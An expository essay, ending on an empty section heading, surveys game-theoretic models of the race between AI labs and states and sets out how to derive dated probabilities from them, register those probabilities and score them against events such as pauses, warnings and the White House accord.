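# Registering and scoring the predictions of AI race models

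## AI race models and the case for testing them in advance

An AI race model is a formal account of how developers or states behave when they compete to build advanced AI and can go faster by taking less care. Most are small models from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early one, in which several teams each choose a level of safety precautions. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have since built many more and used them to argue about real policy questions, such as whether a treaty to pause AI development could hold.

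AI race models can't be checked against a completed race because none exists. One remedy is to derive from each model the probabilities that publicly verifiable events will happen by specific dates, publish those probabilities in advance, and score them once the outcomes are known.

### A two-player example

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts from about the simplest race model possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The players are two countries, though the arithmetic would be the same for two companies. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk.

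Exactly one country reaches AGI first and gets a payoff A, while the other gets a payoff B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents harms such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or a crisis between great powers.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter (numbers chosen only to make the sums easy). The expected payoffs then depend on how bad the disaster is:

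| | Disaster cost c = 1 | Disaster cost c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates, one does not | 7 for the fast one, 3 for the slow one | 5 for the fast one, 1 for the slow one |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

If accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. So both accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6 by both being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If accelerating lowers the payoff by 3, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gets 5 instead of 6, so two careful countries can stay careful.

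But two countries that are both accelerating can also continue to do so. A country whose rival accelerates bears the disaster cost anyway, so slowing down would only give up its even chance of winning. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing course alone. It is the only equilibrium when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, that is, when the expected gain from being the only one to accelerate exceeds the cost of disaster.

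Other models change the players, the choices or the timing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, two states decide how long to spend on safety testing before they deploy. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms split limited resources between speed and safety. All of these models involve a tension between winning and surviving. They are also all hard to test, because nobody can observe quantities like A, c or x directly, and so it is hard to say what a government or a company would have to do to show that a model is wrong.

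### Why ordinary testing fails

Researchers usually test a model of behaviour by comparing it with finished cases, but no AI race has finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still places AGI in the future, and it adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If that is right, one of the two players in the standard story may not be racing. Waiting for a result before testing the models is a poor plan, because one possible result is disaster.

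Historical cases are partial substitutes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long a country has to react when a rival secretly breaks an AI agreement, looks back to the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union placed on strategic arms, though it notes that such agreements are rare. An arms treaty is decent evidence about how rivals check each other's compliance, but much weaker evidence about how a company weighs another month of safety testing against a launch date.

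Registered forecasts rely on studying what developers do during the race, without waiting for it to end. But the relevant actors are few, and they watch each other closely. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of several other American AI firms soon voiced their support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits. As evidence for a model that implies cooperation, those six signatures are worth far less than six independent decisions, because the firms were responding to the same White House initiative, signed on the same day, and had been listening to each other for weeks.

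Modellers can also adjust their models to fit the behaviour they assume. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research into stronger AI. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research into stronger AI. The model also has a parameter for how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and Gan sets it to whatever value makes the labs choose one half, so the model is guaranteed to match the assumed behaviour.

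Gan, who acknowledges this and calls the calibration illustrative, runs the exercise twice, once with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and once with 25%. Both versions give one half because they are fitted to the same assumed behaviour, but they imply different explanations for it, and the fit cannot show which is right. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk that racing adds over a common rule on research in the higher-danger version, and 44% in the lower-danger one. (Both figures average over two ways of doing the calculation.) *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

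Even honest fitting makes it easy for a model to agree with known facts, and an experiment from July 2026 shows how easy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race that people played in pairs over repeated rounds. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it added to that player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

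The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to play more safely under a 90% ceiling than under a 60% one, and they expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Looking through the results afterwards, they found that people tended to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. They then built a model with four simple strategies, and it reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups.

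That later model may well be right, but its makers already knew the results when they built it, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. Because Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses and labelled the later analysis as exploratory, readers can tell the predictions from the explanation that came afterwards. Without the registration, readers could easily have seen only a model that fits the results.

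(The players were also not AI developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models through the same game, and their play was more extreme and less varied than people's. When two sets of stand-ins behave differently from each other, it's hard to know which of them, if either, resembles a company's board.)

### What makes a forecast a registered forecast

A registered forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. The forecaster puts it on public record, in a form nobody can alter, before anyone knows the outcome. Race researchers already produce several things that look similar, but each lacks at least one of these features.

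Fitting past data is one of them. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of China and the United States, ties the efficiency of Chinese AI to the gap between the best American and Chinese models on benchmark tests, which shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The simulation then projects each country's total output. Its authors could register the projection. They could not register the fit, because the gap was public before they drew the curve. (And even the projection concerns output, whereas a race model is about what governments and companies *choose*.)

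Scenarios contain many dates. AI 2027, a well-known scenario that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through a datacentre boom, the theft of its best model by Chinese spies and a fateful choice in 2027. In Plan A, which *Agreements Have a Clock* discusses, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt work on the most advanced systems in 2035 and let it resume in 2040. Writing out one path in this much detail is a good way to notice problems that a two-by-two table hides. But nobody can score the behaviour of a fictional company, and Plan A only describes a course that two countries could take. To turn Plan A into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how likely the countries are to sign by the end of 2029 and define what counts as signing.

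Theorems about AI races are further from testable predictions than they look. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and getting ahead of that knowledge exposes both firms to a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the equilibria depend on the level of danger. Below a lower cutoff, lasting joint restraint from a level start is not an equilibrium. Above an upper cutoff, all-out racing is not an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both are. In one of their numerical illustrations, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9, so both outcomes are equilibria.

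The models' theorems have the form "if the danger is this high, then these outcomes are stable", and they stay true whatever Google or OpenAI does next year. If firms raced when the theorem seemed to rule it out, we would naturally conclude that the danger was lower than people thought, or that real firms differ from the ones in the model. At a danger of 0.9, we could not tell whether the firms would race or hold back, even with perfect measurement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) state the same limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, writing that their framework "does not make claims about what strategy the other player will play".

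To turn race models into registered forecasts, researchers take two or more models and look for a situation in which they imply different behaviour. They add bridging assumptions, which connect abstract quantities such as c to things people can observe, and derive a probability from each model. They choose events that will resolve soon enough to be useful and write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event took place. They publish all of this with a reliable date. Once the deadlines pass, they score each model with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest probability. They also score a simple baseline, such as the past frequency of the event. They work out how many resolved forecasts it would take to tell the models apart, preferably before drawing any conclusions from the scores.

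### What race modellers have published so far

Nobody seems to have done this with a race model yet. As of early December 2026, four searches of research preprints from 2025 onward and one general web search found no race model that gives dated probabilities about named developers or states. These narrow searches did not cover news reports and could have missed a probability given in an appendix, so such a model may exist.

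Gan's paper comes closest to making a testable prediction, but falls short. It names the six signatories of the White House accord (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) and concludes, "In the model, the accord will not slow the race". This claim has real actors, a real event and a direction, but no date or probability, and Gan measures the race by the share of computing power that each lab devotes to research. Two people could look back on 2027 and disagree about whether Gan was right.

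Other models that name countries stop short of a forecast that could be scored. Abraham and colleagues write that if both governments judge the benefits of being first to outweigh the risks, then "both the United States and China will prioritize acceleration over risk mitigation". This claim has no deadline and depends heavily on its condition. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also casts the United States and China as the players and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of the simplest version, but this is a result about the game rather than a forecast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers in its payoff tables beyond their order. That's sensible advice for an argument about incentives, and many modellers would add that they never meant to make predictions. But ranking outcomes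 from best to worst can't establish whether a pause by 2028 has a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

People outside the race-model literature often publish dated numerical forecasts. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027, defined as a score of at least 160 on a capability index. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project moved their median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do. A race model could add predictions of how developers and governments will act, which these forecasts leave out.

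Forecasters have also asked about actions. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before January 1, 2025 because of detected dangerous capabilities. The question opened in September 2023 and resolved to "No" for all three. A race modeller could have registered a probability that autumn. A model in which any delay lets a rival win would have given a low probability, and one in which restraint is stable would have given a higher one. If both probabilities had been low, the three "No" answers would have given little reason to prefer one model over the other. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues claim that rising concern about superintelligence makes a stable moratorium "increasingly plausible". Nobody could register that claim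 as it stands, because it sets no date by which a moratorium should appear, so another ten years without one would not contradict it.

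## Where the main families of race model disagree

A forecast can help to choose between race models only if the models predict different behaviour. Most of them belong to one of five families, which differ in what drives the race: a single contest for a prize, a shared danger that changes over time, imitation of whoever is doing well, private information, or rivalry between states. Their predictions differ most clearly on what developers do when a rival draws close, when a rival slows down, when somebody publishes a warning, and when labs keep their best AI models hidden for longer.

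### One-shot contests for a prize

In a one-shot contest, such as the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses how careful to be only once. In a simple case, two teams know each other's capability. Each picks a level of precautions s between 0 and 1, and its speed is its capability minus s. The faster team wins, and it then avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures how much a team minds losing.

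If the leader's capability is higher by Δ and its level of precautions is s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own precautions below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff slightly below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore deter the follower as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and its best choice is s = Δ/e, or full precautions if Δ is larger than e. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows precautions of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the follower narrows the gap to 0.1, the leader's precautions fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

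When a rival draws close, the leader takes fewer precautions. Secrecy is surprisingly good for safety in this model, because a leader that can't see the gap can't reduce its precautions as the gap narrows. Roussel and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add market structure. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three modellers work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The cutoff also matters for policies on computing power, because giving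 every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but makes it more or less dangerous on arrival depending on which side of the cutoff the industry is on.

In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. But everyone moves only once, so no one can react to later news. Predicting what happens when a rival draws close therefore means comparing two separate races, one with a wide gap and one with a narrow gap. A forecaster has to assume that a real lab would move from one to the other as the gap changed.

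### Continuous races under a shared danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like. A firm's profit rises by α for each unit its own AI improves and falls by β for each unit its rival's improves. Safety knowledge advances at speed g, measured as a fraction of a firm's top speed. The danger λ is the constant disaster rate that would make racing as unattractive as the true, changing danger does. Joint restraint cannot last if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and all-out racing is not an equilibrium if λ is above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, as in the earlier illustration.

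Both formulas compare danger with lost growth. Firms that race move ahead of safety knowledge at speed 1 − g. If both race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β from its rival's, so racing together benefits them only while the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival will race regardless, a firm loses β either way and would give up the full α by slowing down, so it will slow down alone only if the danger is above (1 − g)α.

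In this model's restrained equilibrium, the firm behind develops at full speed, while the firm ahead may run on for a while but then holds back until its rival or safety knowledge catches up. Once both firms are level with safety knowledge, they advance together at its speed. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader races forever instead of waiting. In the racing equilibrium, both firms develop at full speed whatever the gap. In the one-shot contest, a leader cuts corners because its rival has drawn close, but neither equilibrium in this model has that effect.

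The effect of a slowdown depends on which equilibrium the firms are in. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a racing rival earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. At the same level of danger, a slowdown that the rival goes on to match leads to permanent safety.

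*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a harsher version in which a firm that stops can never restart. A firm is ready to stop once the proportional gain in profit from continuing, with its rival held in place, no longer exceeds the disaster rate. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will too. That fits what some lab leaders have said. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". I wouldn't put much weight on an answer like that, since it doesn't commit him to anything.

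Hidden progress undermines this kind of restraint and makes racing more likely, the reverse of the information hazard in the one-shot contest. If it takes too long to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, internal models stay invisible for a period L before deployment, so a firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. When danger is intermediate and the disaster rate is capped, restraint survives only if L is short enough.

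*Racing to Ruin* also covers firms that suspect their rival would never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop *harder* to sustain, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. The early stop returns only when detection becomes faster still. If more openness led to less restraint, that would count against the simpler model but not necessarily against the whole family.

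Gan asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger, and V is the amount by which an extra month cuts the cumulative disaster risk. A racing lab slows down until

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The first term multiplies r by N because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. With three labs, Gan's numbers give 0.75% a month for the first term and 7.5% for the second, so a lab wants a risk cut of about 8.3% before it accepts a month's delay. Under a rule binding all the labs, a cut of 0.25% would be enough. The labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months if they race and 69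 months under the common rule, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

When one of Gan's three labs unilaterally cuts its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals slow only partly, from 50% of their computing power on research to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A small slowdown can make rivals either slow down or speed up. With N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps by merely surviving, and speed up if it is less. That multiple is 3 for three labs and 24 for six, so the same pledge could slow rivals in a small industry and speed them up in a larger one. With Gan's own numbers, the prize is exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

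In Gan's model, each lab fixes its research share for the whole period, so it cannot react when a rival draws close. But if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan therefore agrees with Fudenberg and Koh about secrecy.

The two models differ on the effect of faster progress in safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes restraint easier to sustain. In Gan's, when safety research becomes 25% more productive, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which offsets part of the safety gain. The models should differ less on the effect of a published warning. If it raises everyone's estimate of the danger, it makes restraint more likely in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in Gan's it raises V, so labs do less research.

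### Evolutionary models

Players in an evolutionary model copy whoever is doing better rather than working out an equilibrium, and the modeller calculates which behaviour spreads. *To regulate or not* (2019) sets out a baseline model for AI, in which reaching the goal takes W rounds of development. Unsafe players skip some ethical or safety procedures and move s times as fast as safe players, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A setback affects only the player who suffers it, so safe players lose nothing directly when an unsafe player has one.

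A simplified version shows how such a race turns out. Suppose the final prize outweighs everything the players earn on the way, and measure payoffs per round. Two safe players split the prize and get ½ each. An unsafe player who meets a safe one always finishes first and gets s if no setback occurs, while the safe player gets nothing. Two unsafe players get s/2 each if they avoid setbacks. With p as the chance of a setback, three levels of risk matter:

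- Above p = 1 − 1/s, two players are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe.
- Above p = 1 − 1/(2s), a player facing a safe opponent does best to be safe too.
- Above p = 1 − 1/(3s), safe play does better against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is roughly what it needs in order to spread by imitation.

If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, the three levels are 33%, 67% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation tends to spread unsafe behaviour even though everyone would be better off without it. (The race experiment described earlier used the same speed advantage.)

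In this baseline, players don't respond when a rival draws close, because each has a fixed habit. When a rival slows down, caution is the best reply only if the risk is already high, and at lower risks cutting corners remains the best reply. A warning promotes safe behaviour to the extent that it convinces developers that *they* would suffer the setback, and a warning about a danger to everyone would do less. The most distinctive prediction is about timing. If labs imitate success, others should follow some months after a lab drops a safeguard and prospers, even if the size of the prize and the distance between competitors have not changed.

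### Private information and warnings

Defenders learn from a public warning that a danger exists, but competitors may also learn that the lab that issued it has made progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) works out when the news about progress matters more. In Ding's model, a lab finds verifiable evidence that its AI system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. A rival then decides whether to speed up its next research push.

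Speeding up costs the rival c, plus an extra h now that it knows the danger is real. It gains v_H if the warning lab has reached an advanced stage and the market is still worth contesting, and v_L if the lab has not. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced is at least

u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L).

In Ding's example, c and h are both 3, v_H is 10 and v_L is 0, so u is 60%. Among labs that find such evidence, 70% are advanced, which is above u, so warnings cause some acceleration.

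Advanced labs have the most to lose from a chase, so they stay silent more often. In one version of the example, 18% of advanced labs with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28% of other labs with such evidence. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress and speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If labs can also report confidentially to defenders, the rival speeds up after about 8% of public warnings. Ding also proves that as long as labs get no outside reward for reporting, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident even though they provoke rivals. A forecaster who sees a rival speed up after a warning therefore cannot conclude that the warning did harm.

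*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* gives a different reason why warnings fail. In its model, two labs each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set the threshold for action so high that even compelling warnings produce no coordinated response. A lab also damages trust in shared evidence if it shares selectively to make a danger look worse. A warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify it independently.

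A warning is therefore likely to make a rival speed up in Ding's model, but to have no effect on the rival in the early-warning model. An episode from April 2026 shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which of these happened. Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which sounds like the distrust in the early-warning model. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. This could look like an attempt to catch up, although the programme dated from February. As Ding points out, public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

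Secrecy strengthens the acceleration in Ding's model because a warning reveals more to a rival about how advanced the other lab is when labs hide more. If the rival already knew this, it would learn from the warning only that the danger is real, which is a reason to slow down.

### Rivalry between states

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C, which can be greater than 1. The result also depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is whether superintelligence can be built.

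Suppose, in a simple case, that the winner takes everything and a racing state always beats a pausing one of equal strength. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 if C is below about 2.3. Now suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win even while pausing. Pausing gives it 1, so it has no reason to race at any C. Closing the gap therefore gives the leader a reason to race unless C is high. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the pressure to race is greatest when states are evenly matched.

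In one model of a race between the United States and China, there are four possible situations. Both states pause if catastrophe looks bad enough, and both race if it looks mild enough. In between, either each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, or the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A unilateral American pause could therefore lead China to pause or leave its behaviour unchanged, depending on how wide the gap between them is and how seriously each government takes the danger.

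Models in this family disagree about whether warnings slow the race. For Roussel and colleagues, anything that makes losing control look worse makes a moratorium more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a "warning shot", meaning a serious but limited AI disaster. If the loser of the race gets almost nothing, the disaster doesn't reduce the pressure to deploy first. A state that trusts its own system more than its rival's will even speed up, because the disaster makes it more afraid of the rival deploying first. On this view, a warning shot slows the race only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for the harm caused.

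Some accounts also give states the option of attacking a rival. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's 2025 proposal would sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. If the threat works, a state close to a decisive lead should hold back or suffer an attack, whereas in most other models it should win. But a state can only threaten projects that it can find, so hidden capabilities weaken this deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which has no formal model, adds that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes. Rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and fear of being overtaken could make them quick to attack in a crisis.

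### Which events could tell the families apart

All five families imply that a bigger reward for coming first produces more speed or less care. A larger α raises both of Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, a larger π raises the hurdle in Gan's equation, and a larger v_H makes Ding's rival more willing to give chase. Suppose that investors come to value the leading lab far more highly, and that every family gives a 95% chance that the lab's competitors will increase their research spending within a year. Whether or not they do, our relative confidence in the families should stay the same, because every family gave the outcome the same probability. If they don't, that would be a reason to doubt race models as a group.

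An outcome favours one model over another by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If one model gives an event 80% and another gives it 60%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.33. If the second model had instead rated the event unlikely, at 20%, the factor would be 4. Predictions that differ only in degree still carry information, but it takes many more of them to reach a conclusion.

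A difference in sign between models is useful only if each model's prediction is definite. Between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, a forecaster has to state in advance how likely racing and restraint each are, because otherwise either result could be counted as fitting the model. The same applies to small slowdowns in Gan's model, where the direction of the effect depends on the size of the prize.

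In the table, "faster" means more speed or fewer precautions, "slower" means the reverse, and a dash means the family has no clear prediction without further assumptions.

| Event, and whose response to watch | One-shot contests | Continuous races | Evolutionary models | Private information | State rivalry | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival draws close: the leader | Faster | Slower or no change | No change | – | Faster, unless catastrophe looks very costly | Opposite signs |
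| A lab or state makes a large, credible cut in speed: its rivals | Slower | Partly slower, or no change if racing is entrenched | Slower only if the risk is high | – | Slower if there is trust, otherwise no change | Degree only |
| A lab publishes a credible warning: its rivals | – | Slower | Slower if they fear for themselves | Faster or no change | Slower, or faster if the winner takes all | Opposite signs |
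| Labs hide their best models for longer: all developers | Slower | Usually faster | – | Faster after a warning | Faster where trust or deterrence fails | Opposite signs |
| The reward for coming first grows: all developers | Faster | Faster | Faster, up to a point | Faster | Faster | Agreement, so the result cannot separate them |

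## Turning a race model into dated probabilities

To register a forecast, a modeller has to turn a result like "restraint is stable if the danger is above this cutoff" into a claim like "there is a 28% chance that this lab will announce a pause in 2027". The model provides only part of what this requires. The modeller also needs bridging assumptions that connect the model to real labs and dates, and probabilities for whatever the model leaves open.

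Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms under a shared danger is a convenient example because its main theorem is exact. Its two cutoffs divide the possible levels of danger into three regions, labeled here racing-only, mixed and pacing-only. Pacing means holding development to the speed of safety knowledge. In the mixed region, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

### Connecting the model to events and dates

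A forecaster might predict whether a named leading lab will publicly announce a pause in developing more capable models during 2027. In the model, a pause is a speed of zero, and pacing firms stop only while they are ahead of safety knowledge. A pacing lab might therefore never announce a pause, and a racing lab might announce one for legal or commercial reasons. As bridging assumptions, the forecaster might give an announcement a 60% chance under pacing and a 5% chance under racing.

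The forecaster also needs a probability distribution for the model's parameters. With the illustrative values used earlier, the cutoffs for the danger are 0.5 and 1. If the danger has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 0.6 and a 50% chance of falling between 0.37 and 1, the probabilities are 40% for the racing-only region, 35% for the mixed region and 25% for the pacing-only region.

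These are rates of disaster per unit of time, and the forecaster has to decide how long a unit is. A danger of 0.6 means a 45% chance of disaster in the first year of racing if the unit is a year, but about 6% a year if the unit is a decade. Someone who believes the risk is 6% a year therefore gets the 40/35/25 split if they measure in decades. If they measure in years, almost all of their probability falls in the racing-only region, and they give a pause a probability of about 5%.

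Neither a year nor a decade works well as the model's unit of time. The model requires firms to discount the future faster than joint racing makes their profits grow. If the unit is a year, the discount rate must be above 100% a year. If it is a decade, joint racing raises profits by only about 10% a year, which seems slow for AI.

### Choosing between equilibria

Let s be the probability that firms in the mixed region end up pacing. The total probability of pacing is then 0.25 + 0.35s, and

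P(pause) = 0.05 + 0.55 × (0.25 + 0.35s),

where 0.55 is the difference between the 60% and 5% chances of an announcement. If the firms pace half the time, the forecast is 0.28. If they never do, it is 0.19, and if they always do, it is 0.38.

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem does not determine s, because it does not specify how firms arrive at one equilibrium or the other. Both firms do better under pacing throughout the interior of the mixed region, so a forecaster who expects firms to reach the outcome they both prefer would choose 0.38.

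Another standard rule, risk dominance, can favour the opposite outcome. In a two-player game with symmetric payoffs, it selects the action that does better against a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. In the two-country game described earlier, with a disaster penalty of 3, accelerating earns an average of 4 against such a rival and taking care earns 3.5, so the rule selects accelerating, although both countries would prefer mutual care.

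Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, faced the same difficulty when testing Nash equilibrium against 142 games played in experiments. They reported its accuracy with the best-fitting equilibrium, with the worst-fitting one, and on average over all of them. Choosing the best-fitting equilibrium requires knowing the results, so it can't produce a forecast. Averaging over racing and pacing isn't enough for Fudenberg and Koh's model either, because it has other equilibria. Under some conditions, firms can take turns developing and both earn more than they would by pacing.

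Theorists disagree about what to predict when a game has several equilibria. *A Predictive Theory of Games* argues that game theory should produce a probability distribution over everything the players might jointly do, instead of a single equilibrium concept. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) keeps the whole set of solutions and uses it to determine which outcomes could arise and which must. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, also predict sets, but they penalize larger ones. In their data, sets covering 5% of the possible choices contained 58% of the choices people made.

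For the pause, the probabilities range from 0.19 to 0.38. Reporting a range is honest but makes scoring awkward, so a modeller could register the three values of s as three versions of the model and name one in advance as the main forecast.

Even this range may be too narrow. When firms can hide their internal models for any length of time before deployment, joint racing is always a Nash equilibrium outcome, even at dangers that would otherwise rule it out. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than the one behind the three regions. The outcome in the pacing-only region then also depends on which equilibrium the firms play, and the bottom of the range falls from 0.19 to 0.05. The forecast also depends on the starting position, because under the pacing strategy a leader too far ahead of safety knowledge races forever. If that is true in 30% of the cases counted as pacing, the main forecast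 falls from 0.28 to 0.21.

### Allowing for mistakes

An equilibrium often gives some actions a probability of exactly zero. In 82% of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, at least one person took an action that every Nash equilibrium had ruled out. A single such action would refute a model, however well it had predicted everything else. To avoid this, they assumed that each player sometimes chooses at random. If a racing lab chooses at random 10% of the time, with equal chances of announcing a pause or not, it announces one 5% of the time, the figure used above.

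Random choice makes ruinous mistakes as likely as trivial ones. Under quantal response, an alternative that Wright and Leyton-Brown also tested, people are more likely to make a mistake when it reduces their payoff only slightly. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(kU), where U is its payoff and k measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. The leader described earlier earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while. If we treat this as a single choice, the leader's chance of slowing is 37% if k is 100 and about 0.5% if k is 1,000. The right k also depends on the units of payoff, so a value fitted to students playing for cents doesn't carry over to a company worth a trillion dollars.

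### Simulating the forecast

The sum for one event fits on a line, but a model with many uncertain parameters needs a simulation:

1. Draw a value for each parameter from its distribution.
2. Work out which equilibria exist at those values, and if there are several, pick one with the registered probabilities.
3. Draw what each lab does, and when, including mistakes.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, and count the share of runs in which the event happens by the deadline.

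The dates come from the "when" in step 3. If announcements arrive at a constant rate in each case, set to give 60% and 5% over the year, the forecast is 17% by the end of June 2027, 28% by the end of 2027 and 41% by the end of 2028.

The same runs also give the probability that events happen together. Suppose a second lab has the same chances as the first, and the two labs' outcomes are independent once the equilibrium is settled. The simulation then gives a 15% chance that both announce a pause in 2027. This is higher than the 8% found by multiplying 28% by 28%, because the labs share an equilibrium.

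### Gan's claim about the White House accord

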